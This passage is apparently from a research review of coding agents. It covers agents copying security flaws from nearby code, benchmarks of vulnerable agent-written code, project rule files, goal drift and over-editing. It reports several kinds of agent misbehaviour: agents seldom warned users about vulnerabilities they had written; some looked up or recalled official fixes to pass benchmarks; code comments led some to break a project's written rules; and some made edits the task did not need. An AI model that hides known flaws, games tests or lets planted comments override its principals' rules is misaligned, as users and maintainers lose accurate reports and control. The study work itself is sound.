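The functionality check is also much weaker than for the web services, because an implementation counts as working if the project builds. Code that does only half the job, or rejects valid input, can build and never reach the dangerous step, and the study would count it as secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's 91 percent is therefore the share of attempts that compiled and did not crash on one particular input, and the share of correct implementations may be lower. This makes the absolute rates unreliable, but it can hardly explain the gap between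 the two contexts, because agents in the insecure context more often wrote code that crashed.

### The same kind of flaw

Sun and colleagues used the web services to test whether agents continue the general quality of the code they read or copy specific flaws. They made the neighbours insecure in one CWE class at a time and kept them secure in the others. The agents wrote more vulnerabilities of that class, with the largest increases for poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting (a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser). The changes were small and had no consistent direction when the neighbours were insecure in a different class, or when none of their vulnerability classes applied to the new service.

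This fits copying much better than general carelessness. Copying would also make the overall quality of a codebase a poor guide to the risk in a particular task. In the web shop, MD5 in the login code would matter for the password reset feature, but a careless file upload elsewhere would matter very little. However, even the main effects in this set-up are only a few points, so a weak general influence could go unnoticed.

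### Instructions to follow the style or to be careful

In all the main comparisons, the prompt contained nothing about security or following existing code. Sun and colleagues repeated these comparisons with one or two sentences added to the prompt.

In one version, the prompt told the agent to explore how the repository organizes its code and "follow the same structure and code style". Developers often ask for this, and the instruction doesn't mention copying security flaws, but it made the agents more sensitive to the security of the existing code. In the C and C++ tasks, the gap between secure and insecure contexts grew for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points. In the web service tasks, GLM 5.3's loss from insecure surrounding code doubled from 4.5 to 9 points, and the gains from secure surrounding code also grew.

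Some of this may be because the agents read more. Unlike the default prompt, the instruction for the web services mentioned the neighbours and told the agents to look through them. An agent that opens five neighbours has more to copy than one that opens none, even if it is no more inclined to copy.

Another version of the prompt included the warning "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." In the C and C++ tasks, this improved every agent's results in the insecure context and narrowed the gap with the secure context, though all of them still did better in the secure one. The effect was less consistent with the web services. Claude Opus 5 did as well beside insecure neighbours as with none, GLM 5.3 recovered part of its loss, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve.

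Agents also benefited less from secure neighbouring code when given the warning than when told to follow that code's style. Sun and colleagues conclude that caution makes agents rely less on existing code in general, without helping them tell good patterns from bad ones. This is plausible, since an agent that could reliably tell them apart would still benefit from secure code while avoiding the harm from insecure code. But the conclusion rests on differences of a few points in the web services, where the measurements are least certain.

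The last version asked the agent to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, without mentioning existing code. In the C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's secure pass rate rose from 42 to 68 percent in the insecure context and from 91 to 100 percent in the secure one, which narrowed the gap from 49 points to 32. This general reminder narrowed the gap more than the warning about existing code did for the three agents that used Claude Code as their harness, but the warning worked better for the two OpenAI models, which ran in Codex.

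The weak functionality check matters more for these results than for the main comparison, because an agent that has just read a warning may add extra checks that reject valid input. In the C and C++ tasks, that would count as an improvement. The web services have proper functionality tests, and there the general reminder also substantially raised the secure pass rate for all three agents when they had no neighbours, so the benefit is probably real. The reminder reduced the harm from insecure neighbours but did not eliminate it.

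### Agents often find the bug when asked

An agent might copy a vulnerability because it does not know that the code is vulnerable. To test this, Sun and colleagues went back to vulnerable implementations that three of the agents had written in the insecure C and C++ repositories. They continued each conversation in two separate ways, either asking the agent to review its code for bugs or asking why it had implemented the code this way.

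They also checked the messages all five agents wrote when they finished their work, before anyone asked about bugs, and counted how many warned the user about the vulnerability.

| Agent | Found the bug when asked to review | Said it had followed similar flawed code | Had warned the user unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |
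| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | not tested | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | not tested | 0% |

On average, the agents found the bug they had just written in 69.9 percent of reviews. The researchers checked the answers by hand and counted only those that identified the specific vulnerability, not vague remarks about memory safety.

Still, the question prompts the agent to look for bugs, and every implementation in these cases had one. Sun and colleagues did not ask the same question about secure implementations. If the agents would have reported missing checks in those too, their success here would be less impressive, and developers who relied on such reviews would have to sort through many false alarms. An agent that lists several suspicions also has several chances to name the right one. The sample is also small, since each agent had at most 60 implementations to review.

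Finding a bug on review is also easier than avoiding it while writing. During review, the agent can focus on a short piece of code and a single question. While writing, it is also trying to understand the project, match the description and produce code that compiles. Human programmers often find mistakes on a second reading that they missed the first time, so an agent's finding a bug on review does not show that it wrote the bug knowingly.

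In 76.5 percent of cases on average, the agent said that it had followed another piece of code, and that code contained a similar vulnerability. This explanation may be right, but it isn't necessarily a report of what caused the choice. A model explaining its earlier work produces a plausible account from the record of the conversation, which here includes its reading the similar code shortly before writing its own. The comparison between contexts is better evidence, because changing the similar code changed the result. Before writing any code in the OpenSC example, the agent also said that it was using the MyEID pattern.

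Sun and colleagues suggest that agents may put consistency with the repository above security. The results fit that explanation, in which the agent weighs the two aims and chooses the wrong one. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the agent copied code that did the job without considering its security. The answers to the review question slightly favour the simpler explanation, because a single neutral question was usually enough for the agent to identify the problem.

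An agent can also report a problem instead of conforming to the existing code or correcting it, but these agents rarely gave unprompted warnings. Three of the five never warned the user about the vulnerability, and the other two did so in about one case in seventeen and one in eight. The two language models that classified the messages were told to count only warnings about the specific vulnerability and to choose the lower category when in doubt, so they may have excluded some useful cautions. Still, a developer who read only the agents' closing messages would have learned of very few of these vulnerabilities.

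### Why an earlier experiment found no effect

In the single-prompt experiment by Wu and colleagues, the average difference was only 3.3 points. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the corresponding gap between secure and insecure contexts was 7.8 points for the web services and 35.4 points for the C and C++ tasks. The web services result is therefore closer to the null result from Wu and colleagues than to the C and C++ result.

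The most important difference is probably how closely the existing code matches the task. Wu and colleagues mainly asked for a function from a different domain. Sun and colleagues tested a similar case, web services whose neighbours had only vulnerabilities that did not apply to them, and also found small and inconsistent changes. In the OpenSC task, by contrast, the new code had to perform the same risky operation as the existing code, so an agent could copy the operation and omit the check in one step.

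The number of examples may also contribute, since the models in the earlier experiment saw one function, while the agents could find several pieces of related code with the same flaw. In the web services, the influence grew with the number of neighbours.

The difference in how the studies measured security is another likely factor. Wu and colleagues relied on a language model's judgement, while Sun and colleagues attacked the running services and ran the C and C++ programs on an input known to cause a crash. The attacks and crash tests miss other vulnerabilities but rarely produce false positives.

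It is harder to say whether working as an agent itself makes a difference. The models in the two studies are about a year apart, and the agents could search, edit and test. The experiments do not isolate the effect of any of these differences. Neither study ran a direct test, which would put the MyEID function and the SetCOS task into a single prompt and compare the results with those of an agent that has to find the function itself.

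One result from the earlier study is still hard to reconcile with the later one. Wu and colleagues report no effect even from the prompt that demanded exact imitation, but with agents, a mild request to follow the style increased the influence of existing code. The reason is unclear, but the reassuring conclusion from single examples does not carry over to an agent working beside code that does nearly the same job.

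### How often agents write insecure code in real repositories

The ETH experiments measure how much existing code changes the result. For how often agents write insecure code in real projects as they find them, the best source is SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* ("Vibe coding" means describing the desired software to an agent and hardly reviewing the code it writes.)

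Each task begins with a vulnerability that programmers had found and fixed in an open-source Python project. The researchers went back to the version before the fix and used an agent to remove the whole vulnerable feature and write a request for it that gave no security guidance. The agent under test then had to reimplement the feature. On average, the projects had 236,000 lines of code and the reference solution was 175 lines long. The researchers ran the project's functionality tests on the result, along with security tests based on those the programmers had added with the fix. In one task, the agent has to write a function that copies a repository in GitPython, a library for working with version histories. A solution that works but doesn't check for unsafe options fails the security tests.

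Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent harness did best on functionality, producing working code for 57 percent of the tasks. Only 11.8 percent of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. In their 2026 conference slides, Zhao and colleagues report that the average share of solutions that were both working and secure was below 10 percent across 12 combinations of model and harness.

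These figures cover only tasks that a human programmer had already got wrong, so the original code would have scored zero by construction. They show that agents get most of these tasks wrong too, but not that four fifths of all agent-written code is vulnerable.

The SusVibes results also do not show why agents write vulnerable code. SusVibes removes the vulnerable feature but leaves the rest of the project as it was before the fix, and some of that code may contain the same flaw. An agent could have copied the flaw from there, learned it in training, or failed to think of the danger. Measuring how much propagation contributes would require repairing the related code in these projects and rerunning the same tasks, as Sun and colleagues did with theirs.

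Zhao and colleagues tried hints, either requiring the agent to first identify which kinds of weakness the task might involve or telling it the right ones. The share of secure solutions rose by about 3 points, while the share of working solutions fell by as much as 7. GPT-5.6 Sol gained much more from a general reminder in the C and C++ tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested older models on larger tasks, and SusVibes has real functionality tests, which expose solutions that become safer by leaving out features.

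Endor Labs, a company that sells software-security tools, has run newer models on an extended version of SusVibes. In Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code wrote working solutions for 45.3 percent of the tasks and secure ones for 6.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, tested in the same harness in March 2026, reached 78.2 and 10.6 percent. The newer model solved many more tasks, but in both cases between 86 and 87 percent of the working solutions were insecure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Codex did better on security with fewer working solutions, at 17.3 and 62.6 percent, according to Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*

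Small differences on this leaderboard mean little. For the same model, editor and test date, one Endor Labs page lists a secure share of 7.8 percent and the other lists 11.2 percent. Some agents also found the official fix in the project's version history, as GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do in the OpenSC task. Endor Labs had to add a check for this.

More recent models do better. According to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot*, Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, leads the leaderboard on both measures. In that run, however, the company found signs that the model had recalled known fixes from its training. Endor Labs excludes tasks with this problem from the score but keeps them in the test as traps. It also examines the sequence of edits, because a model can reproduce a known fix and then change it until the final patch no longer resembles it.

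## Tests of whether agents keep a project's own rules

Agents that copy flaws from existing code also copy its harmless conventions, and almost always do so when the nearest files are consistent. They follow rules much less often when the nearby code does not show them, such as a requirement to record every change in a changelog. In two benchmarks from October 2026, agents that had to find a project's rules on their own followed 52 to 66 percent of the rules that applied to their work.

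### Harmless conventions in nearby code

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested whether agents follow a project's code or their own habits. They built a small task manager in Python and asked four agents, two with Claude models and two with OpenAI models, to add an endpoint, a function that answers one kind of web request. They used six choices that are mostly a matter of convention, such as whether to send a task's number as `1` or as the text `"1"`, whether to write `project_id` or `projectId`, and whether to return an error code or raise an exception. The tests accepted both versions of every choice.

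When the project contained no other endpoints, all four agents preferred the same version of each choice. When the researchers added six endpoints that all used the other version, the agents followed those endpoints instead of their trained idioms in 359 of 360 trials. However, the prompt asked the agents to follow the existing code's conventions. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, that instruction made agents more sensitive to insecure code, so agents might conform less often without it.

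The location of the examples could matter more than their number. The task manager had three files of endpoints for tasks and three for projects, and the new endpoint belonged with the tasks. When the task files all used one pattern and the project files all used another, the agents followed the task files about 96 percent of the time. When only one task file differed from the other two, moving the odd example to a different file could change the share of patches that copied it from 0 to 100 percent. Counting how often a pattern appears in a project is therefore a poor way to predict what an agent will write.

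The project files had little influence here because nearer files contradicted them. In the OpenSC task, GPT-5.6 Sol copied a function from the file for another type of card, but the file it was editing had a placeholder instead of a conflicting example.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to make two agents depart from the convention in a project where every existing endpoint conflicted with the version the researchers wanted. When given a written rule that stated the desired version and said it took priority over existing code, the agents wrote working code that followed the rule in 59 of 60 trials. When given a snippet of code in the desired version but no rule, they succeeded in 38 of 60. No agent chose that version unprompted. A snippet shows what new code could look like, but it doesn't tell the agent whether to override the rest of the project.

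### Written and unwritten rules

Developers can put such a rule in the task description, but they have to repeat it for every task. A context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, avoids this because the harness loads it at the start of each session. In four open-source projects, Zhu and colleagues found that a rule in this file raised the number of working patches with the desired version from 0 to 117 out of 120.

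Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular and active projects on GitHub and found a context file in 26 percent of them. Among the 89 projects with the most stars, the share was 60 percent. Half of the projects with context files had no more than 818 words of instructions. Nearly all included at least one rule, and about three quarters had rules on code conventions. (Language models sorted the rules by topic, and a human reviewer often disagreed with them, so the share for code conventions is approximate.)

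Some context files directly address the conflict between a model's training and the codebase. The development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites, can insert text into a project's context file to warn the model that the framework's functions may differ from those in its training data.

Zarzycki reports that about 74 percent of the instructions gave no reason. An agent can follow an unexplained rule in the cases the rule's author had in mind, but it has little basis for deciding what to do in others. If the web shop's context file contained only the rule to use MD5 for warehouse messages, an agent connecting a second warehouse could not determine whether the rule applied. If the file also explained that the old system rejects any other checksum, the agent would have reason to check which checksums the new system accepts.

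Many rules are not in a context file. Some, like Jinja's changelog requirement, are in another document that an agent may never open. Others are unwritten, and an agent has to infer them from code that seldom shows how far a practice should extend.

### Patches that pass the tests but break a rule

He and colleagues give an example of each kind. In Jinja, they asked an agent using the model Qwen 3.5 Flash to add a case-sensitivity option to the `groupby` filter, which sorts items into groups. The agent wrote the feature and tests for it, and updated the function's built-in documentation, including a note about the version in which the behaviour changed. The patch passed all 171 functional checks, but the agent had not added the changelog entry.

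No functional test would catch a missing changelog entry, because a changelog doesn't affect how the program runs. The harm is small, since a maintainer can add the entry or ask for it. But a project that receives many such patches has to spend time on each.

In the Tiktoken example, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a way of encoding long text in overlapping pieces. Tiktoken's existing encoding function has a recovery step for text that its encoder rejects, and a comment explains the reason. The task description told the agent to keep this step in the ordinary path, and it did. In the new path, the agent called the same encoder directly, without the recovery step. All 18 functional checks passed, although the new feature would fail for users on some text that the old function could handle.

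The agent correctly left a deliberate exception alone but did not apply the same precaution in its new code. It almost certainly knew about the recovery step, because the task description mentioned it. It may have taken the request to preserve the old path literally, without considering that the problem described in the comment would also occur in the new path.

The Tiktoken failure is almost the reverse of the OpenSC failure, in which the agent copied existing code that lacked a check. In Tiktoken, the agent failed to copy a precaution that existing code contained. Neither telling agents to copy less nor telling them to copy more would address both failures. In both cases, the agent needed to understand what the existing code protected against.

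### How a tool can infer an unwritten rule

He and colleagues built RepoNorm, a tool that collects a project's rules before an agent starts work. It extracts written rules from documents and settings. It infers unwritten ones, such as how Jinja treats empty sequences, by proposing a rule and looking for code that contradicts it.

The tool starts with a few functions that behave alike. For example, Jinja's `first` and `random` filters both return an "undefined" value when a sequence is empty, though they detect this in different ways. From these two filters, a language model proposes that every filter that reduces a sequence to a single value should return "undefined" when the sequence is empty.

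RepoNorm then lists the functions in the file that defines the filters and checks whether each one supports the rule, contradicts it or falls outside it. If the code is inconclusive, it records the case as unknown. The `last`, `min` and `max` filters also support the proposed rule. But `sum` and `join`, which also reduce a sequence to one value, contradict it.

The proposed rule is therefore too broad. RepoNorm narrows it to filters that select one element from their input, then reruns the check. `sum` and `join` now fall outside the rule, and the other five filters still support it.

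Narrowing a rule until nothing contradicts it can preserve a bad guess. The narrower rule here also makes sense, because an empty sequence has no first or largest element to return, while the sum of no numbers is zero. RepoNorm allows only one revision at this stage, which limits how far it can adjust a rule to fit the examples.

Five filters support the final rule, but two of them, `min` and `max`, reflect a single decision because they call the same helper function. They would treat an empty sequence the same way even if the helper's author had never considered the case. RepoNorm accounts for shared helpers and copied code when it weighs the support for a rule. By this reasoning, thirty files in the web shop that call a single MD5 function would be evidence of one choice about hashing.

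RepoNorm's rule collections are fairly accurate but miss many relevant rules. GPT-6 Astra judged 86 percent of a sample of 300 entries to be correct, and two human reviewers mostly agreed with the model's judgements on a smaller sample. The researchers had separately compiled 160 rules relevant to their test tasks. The collections fully covered 35 of these and partly covered another 28.

### How much the collected rules helped

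To test whether the collected rules help, He and colleagues gave three models 121 programming tasks from six Python projects, with and without them. Automatic checks measured how many of the applicable rules each patch kept. The researchers report relative gains of 7 to 11 percent for all rules and 32 to 45 percent for contribution requirements, such as tests, documentation and changelog entries. The absolute rates, in percent, give a better idea of the size:

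| Model | All rules | Contribution requirements | Rules about behaviour | Rules not stated in the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6 → 72.6 | 33.8 → 49.2 | 96.5 → 96.0 | 52.1 → 61.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63.9 → 68.7 | 32.2 → 43.4 | 94.8 → 93.8 | 50.1 → 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6 → 63.4 | 25.3 → 33.3 | 87.6 → 90.3 | 43.4 → 49.7 |

Compliance across all rules thus rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points. Most of the gain came from contribution requirements, though the agents still missed more than half of those. Extra reading alone does not explain the gain, because compliance hardly changed when the researchers instead supplied general documentation about each project.

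Rules about behaviour cover things like what the program does when it runs and whether it stays compatible with older code. The agents already followed most of these rules without help, probably because breaking one often means failing the task. The collected rules made no clear difference here, so they may do little to prevent omissions like the one in Tiktoken.

Few patches were both correct and fully compliant. With the collected rules, DeepSeek produced ten such patches out of 121, Qwen six and Gemini two. Without the rules, they produced four, three and one. The standard is demanding because more than eight rules applied to the average task. An agent with an independent 73 percent chance of keeping each of eight rules would keep them all about 8 percent of the time.

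All three models were small and inexpensive, and each attempted each task only once per condition. RepoNorm's low coverage also limited the possible gain, since agents can't benefit from rules it failed to collect. The experiment is good evidence that supplying rules helps somewhat, but it does not show how well a stronger model with a complete set of rules would do.

### Rules that agents have to look up

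*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had to look up a project's rules with agents that had them in a single file. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, has 823 mandatory rules from the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects, each with a small program that checks compliance. The agents fixed 500 real bugs and prepared each fix as a complete contribution, with a commit message and a description for the maintainers. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each in two harnesses.

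When the agents were given the web address of the project's rules and told to read them before starting, they followed between 51.8 and 63.8 percent of the applicable rules, depending on the model and harness. Compliance rose to between 56.9 and 71.2 percent when the rules were in a file inside the project. The share of bugs the agents fixed hardly changed.

Agents given only the web address tried to read the rules in 29 percent of runs on average and obtained some of the text in 13 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 76 percent of runs in one harness, while Kimi K2.5 tried in fewer than 4 percent in either harness. The compliance rates in this condition therefore mostly reflect how often an agent's habits and the code it read happened to agree with the rules. Agents opened the local file in 92 percent of runs, so access accounts for only part of the problem.

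The benefit varied by the kind of rule. These are the average compliance rates in the harness OpenHands:

| Kind of rule | Agents look up the rules | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Commit messages and version control | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Descriptions and release notes | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Use of AI | 20.6% | 30.7% |

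Commit messages improved most. The guidelines for Django, a web framework, require subject lines in the past tense with a full stop, while most projects call for the imperative with no full stop. Django also requires an issue number, which Flask, another web framework, prohibits. No single trained habit fits both projects, but an agent that has read the rule can easily comply.

Compliance with style rules improved very little because agents already followed most of them. Dang and colleagues attribute this to training, in which models learn to write conventional Python. The agents may also have copied from nearby files, as the agents in the task manager readily did, and SWE-CC does not separate the two explanations.

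Agents break some style rules. Django's documentation requires `assertIs` for testing boolean values, but in one run the agent used the more common `assertTrue`. `assertTrue` accepts any value that Python treats as true, such as the number 1 or a non-empty list, so a test that uses it could miss a bug that `assertIs` would catch. The existing tests would not reveal this.

The rate for rules on AI use is low partly because an agent working alone cannot satisfy some of them. Of the 823 rules, 18 need a human, for instance to certify that a person has read and understood the change, and most of these 18 are among the 37 rules on AI use. Agents also often failed to disclose the AI tools they used, which many projects require.

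Two engineers reviewed 150 of the checks and accepted about 87 percent, after adjusting for project size. Almost two thirds of the checks are approximate, such as one that detects the past tense by looking for verbs that end in "-ed" or appear on a list. The main result does not depend on the approximate checks, because compliance rates changed by less than 5 percentage points when the researchers used only the exact ones.

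### Task success and cost

Agents may follow written instructions fairly well, but Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found little sign in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that context files make them better at their tasks. They ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written context files, and removed or replaced the files for comparison. The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

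Many harnesses can also have a model write the context file. With these files, the success rate was 2 points lower on the same tasks and 0.5 points lower on 300 tasks from better-known projects, but neither change was statistically significant. Running the agents cost 20 to 23 percent more with these files and about 19 percent more with the developers' own. Agents with context files ran more tests and read more of the project.

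The agents did act on the instructions. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a context file named it and almost never otherwise. Projects that name `uv` are also more likely to need it, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents used `uv` more when the file was present than when it was absent. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) found that agents also followed context files more often than not in commits to real projects.

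This experiment measures success by whether the agent's code passes functional tests. Most project conventions, like Jinja's changelog rule, don't affect whether those tests pass. The null result therefore shows that context files do not noticeably help agents produce working code, but it provides little evidence of whether they help agents keep a project's rules. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues are better evidence on that question.

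Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53 percent of its runs without a context file and 56 percent with one, while Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 59 percent without one and 57 percent with one. The study is too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculated that it would have detected a 30-point difference only 57 percent of the time.

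Khatri also found that patches that narrowly failed did so mostly because of design or programming mistakes that no fact about the project would have prevented. However, one context file seemed to change how an agent worked. It warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt with the warning and 3.7 times without it. The difference may be chance, since it comes from five tasks in one project, but a count of passed tests would miss this benefit.

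### When a written rule opposes a learned value

Agents followed the written rule in the task manager almost every time, but the rule only set the format of a number, and nothing important depended on it. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested rules that conflict with values a model has probably learned in training, such as protecting security and privacy. They put each rule in an AGENTS.md file and checked whether the agent still followed it after several tasks in the same project.

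They used three pairs of values, with a rule for each side:

| Values | Rule for one side | Rule for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and privacy | Export user records with names and contact details intact | Anonymize every record |
| Convenience and security | Put the passwords of test accounts in the source code | Keep those passwords out of the source code |
| Efficiency and security | Trust the earlier login check | Check the login again before each sensitive operation |

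The agent worked through 12 programming requests in random order, each of which gave it a chance to follow or break the rule. The researchers ran every condition ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. In half the conditions, they also added code comments urging the agent to do the opposite of what the rule required.

Violations were rare in most conditions without comments opposing the rule. With such comments, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often broke the rule to export full user records and anonymized them instead. GPT-5 mini went from never breaking this rule to breaking it nearly every time. When the rule required anonymization and the comments opposed it, both models almost always followed the rule. Results were similar for passwords in the source code.

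The efficiency rule produced the clearest change over time. GPT-5 mini was supposed to trust the earlier login check, while comments in the code warned that this was insecure. It broke the rule increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth request. Haiku 4.5 and Grok mostly kept the rule. By the later requests, the agent had both done more work and read more comments, so the two effects are hard to separate. But most conditions without comments showed no such rise, so a long session alone was usually not enough to cause it.

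There were two exceptions to the general pattern. GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly left out the test passwords even without opposing comments. A language model that examined these patches found no sign that this was intentional, so the agents may have failed to follow the rule. Grok was also the only model to clearly give up privacy under pressure. When comments asked for complete data, it exported records without anonymizing them and told the user so, although the context file allowed no exceptions.

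Following the context file may not always be right in these tests. The comments ranged from a colleague's casual tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical breach of European data protection law. The notice prohibited exporting identifiable records, "EFFECTIVE IMMEDIATELY", while the context file cited a data processing agreement that permitted the export. A human developer would have good reason to think that the notice was newer and that ignoring it could be illegal. The sensible response would be to stop and ask, or to anonymize the data and report the conflict. The study scored only the code, so an agent that anonymized the data was counted as breaking the rule even if it reported the conflict.

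Saebo and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that anyone who can add a comment to a project could invent a security concern and lead an agent to disregard the project's legitimate instructions. But an agent that disregards all such notices may miss a real legal problem. The text of the comment may not be enough to tell a real concern from an invented one.

The results may not apply to current agents in ordinary projects. All three models were small and are now old, the codebases were small, and the researchers designed the rules to force a choice between two values. Few projects would require passwords in their source code. The study also did not test conflicts that don't involve safety, such as readability versus speed.

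Still, the web shop's warehouse rule partly resembles these conditions, because a context file that requires MD5 for warehouse messages makes the agent use a function it has learned to regard as insecure. An old comment elsewhere in the code, such as "MD5 is broken, do not use it anywhere", would further discourage the agent from following the rule. Giving a reason for the rule should help, but GPT-5 mini abandoned the rule to export full user records even though that rule also came with a reason.

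## Measurements of agents changing more code than the task needs

When a model fixes a small bug in a single function, it often rewrites far more of the function than the fix requires. The evidence from whole repositories is less clear. Agents change about twice as many lines as developers do, but most of the extra lines are tests, and one large study found that the agents' code was about as necessary as the developers'.

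### Bugs with a known smallest repair

To measure over-editing, researchers need to know how small the change could have been, so Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, created the bugs themselves. They took 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, which supplies a correct function and tests for each problem, and damaged each function in one or two places. For example, they changed `<` to `<=` or shifted the end of a range by one. They kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests.

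Undoing the damage gives a repair of known size. Half of these repairs change a single token (one word, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none changes more than two lines. The functions average about ten lines of executable code.

The edit distance between two versions of a function is the smallest number of tokens that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Zhu, Lim and Kan divide this number by the token count of the longer version, which gives a value between 0 and 1. The excess edit distance is then

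d(model's repair, buggy function) − d(smallest repair, buggy function)

Suppose a buggy function has 50 tokens and needs one of them replaced. The smallest repair has a distance of 1/50, or 0.02. A model returns a working version with 80 tokens, which differs from the buggy one by 35 changes (30 insertions and 5 replacements). Its distance is 35/80, or 0.44, so the excess is 0.42. A model that replaced only the faulty token would have an excess of 0.

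One of the functions had an off-by-one error that could be fixed by changing a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The new lines validated the inputs, converted their data types, filtered out missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line fix passes the same five tests as GPT-5.4's patch. The researchers gave the function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that repaired it every time, the typical patch added from 2 to 60 lines, depending on the model, so the task did not require a long patch.

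Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess was 0.195, which would be about 20 unneeded token changes in a function that stays at 100 tokens. The excess varied widely, though. In a larger set of repairs from five leading models, about a third of the working repairs were no larger than the known smallest one, and only 6 percent had an excess of 0.5 or more.

Models that edited little did not pay for it in correctness. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 92 percent of the functions with an excess of 0.070, while GPT-5.5 repaired 81 percent with an excess of 0.299. (Both companies have released newer models since.)

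A bug can have several good repairs, so a large edit distance does not prove that an edit was unnecessary. An experienced reviewer examined 100 working repairs with a high excess and judged 79 to contain unnecessary edits, 17 to be valid alternatives and 4 to be unclear. This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that a high excess usually indicates unnecessary edits.

### Asking the model to keep the original code

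The request in these tests ended with "Fix and complete my function." Zhu, Lim and Kan repeated the tests with an added instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 settings. The share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points, likely in part because a model that changes less has fewer chances to break something.

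GPT-5.5 with high reasoning roughly halved its excess changes, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Opus 4.7 already had little excess. More specific instructions can be more effective. Several were tested on Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, and a limit of three changed lines reduced its excess from 0.123 to 0.024 with almost no change in correct repairs.

A developer who asks a colleague to "complete" a function may well expect additions, so some of the 0.195 could reflect a reasonable reading of the original request. The added clause keeps the word "complete" but clarifies which reading is intended. "Fix the bug" alone would have been a better baseline request.

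More reasoning did not reliably reduce unneeded changes. With the plain request, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but not for Opus 4.7. With the request to preserve code, it made Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more faithful to the original and DeepSeek V3.2 less so. Larger models did not always make fewer unneeded changes either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, they generally repaired more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

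### Trained idioms and different solutions

Zhu, Lim and Kan had GPT-5.5 label the types of excess edits in the 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. A repair could have several labels.

| Kind of excess edit | Share of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Parsing JSON and handling several input types when one check needed correcting |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Replacing a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
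| Contract drift | 34.7% | Writing one JSON array where the function used to write one record per line |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Adding a legend, a grid and summary lines to a plot |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Adding a built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

GPT-5.5, which labeled these repairs, had also written two fifths of them. Excluding the repairs it wrote, the share with defensive generalization drops to 53 percent and the share with rewritten data flow rises to 70 percent. Other models mostly agreed with its labels, but only moderately on contract drift.

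The defensive checks, plotting extras and fallbacks look like idioms learned in training. The model saw only a problem description and one function, so it cannot have copied them from surrounding project code, and they appear in functions that have little else in common. Rewritten data flow is harder to classify, because the model's new solution may reflect a preferred style or may just be one of many ways to write the same thing. The study did not have the model write each function from scratch, which would have been a useful test of whether the same checks and structures appear.

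Contract drift can fall on either side of this distinction because it describes an effect. The JSON repair passed its tests, but a program that reads the file line by line would probably fail on it. A defensive check can cause similar damage. Suppose the web shop records returned goods as orders with a negative quantity. If an agent fixes a rounding error in the order total and also makes the function reject negative quantities, the shop can no longer process returns.

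GPT-5.4 removed few existing lines, and most of its 60 lines were new code. But the additions still changed the existing function for its callers, because their data now goes through new checks and conversions.

### Patch size in whole repositories

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, compared patches from 28 automated repair systems with the developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. They took the systems from the benchmark's public leaderboard in November 2025 and counted only patches that solved the issue. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers, and the median system changed 122 percent more. The systems also tended to make the code more complicated, with a median increase in branching 44 percent larger than the developers'.

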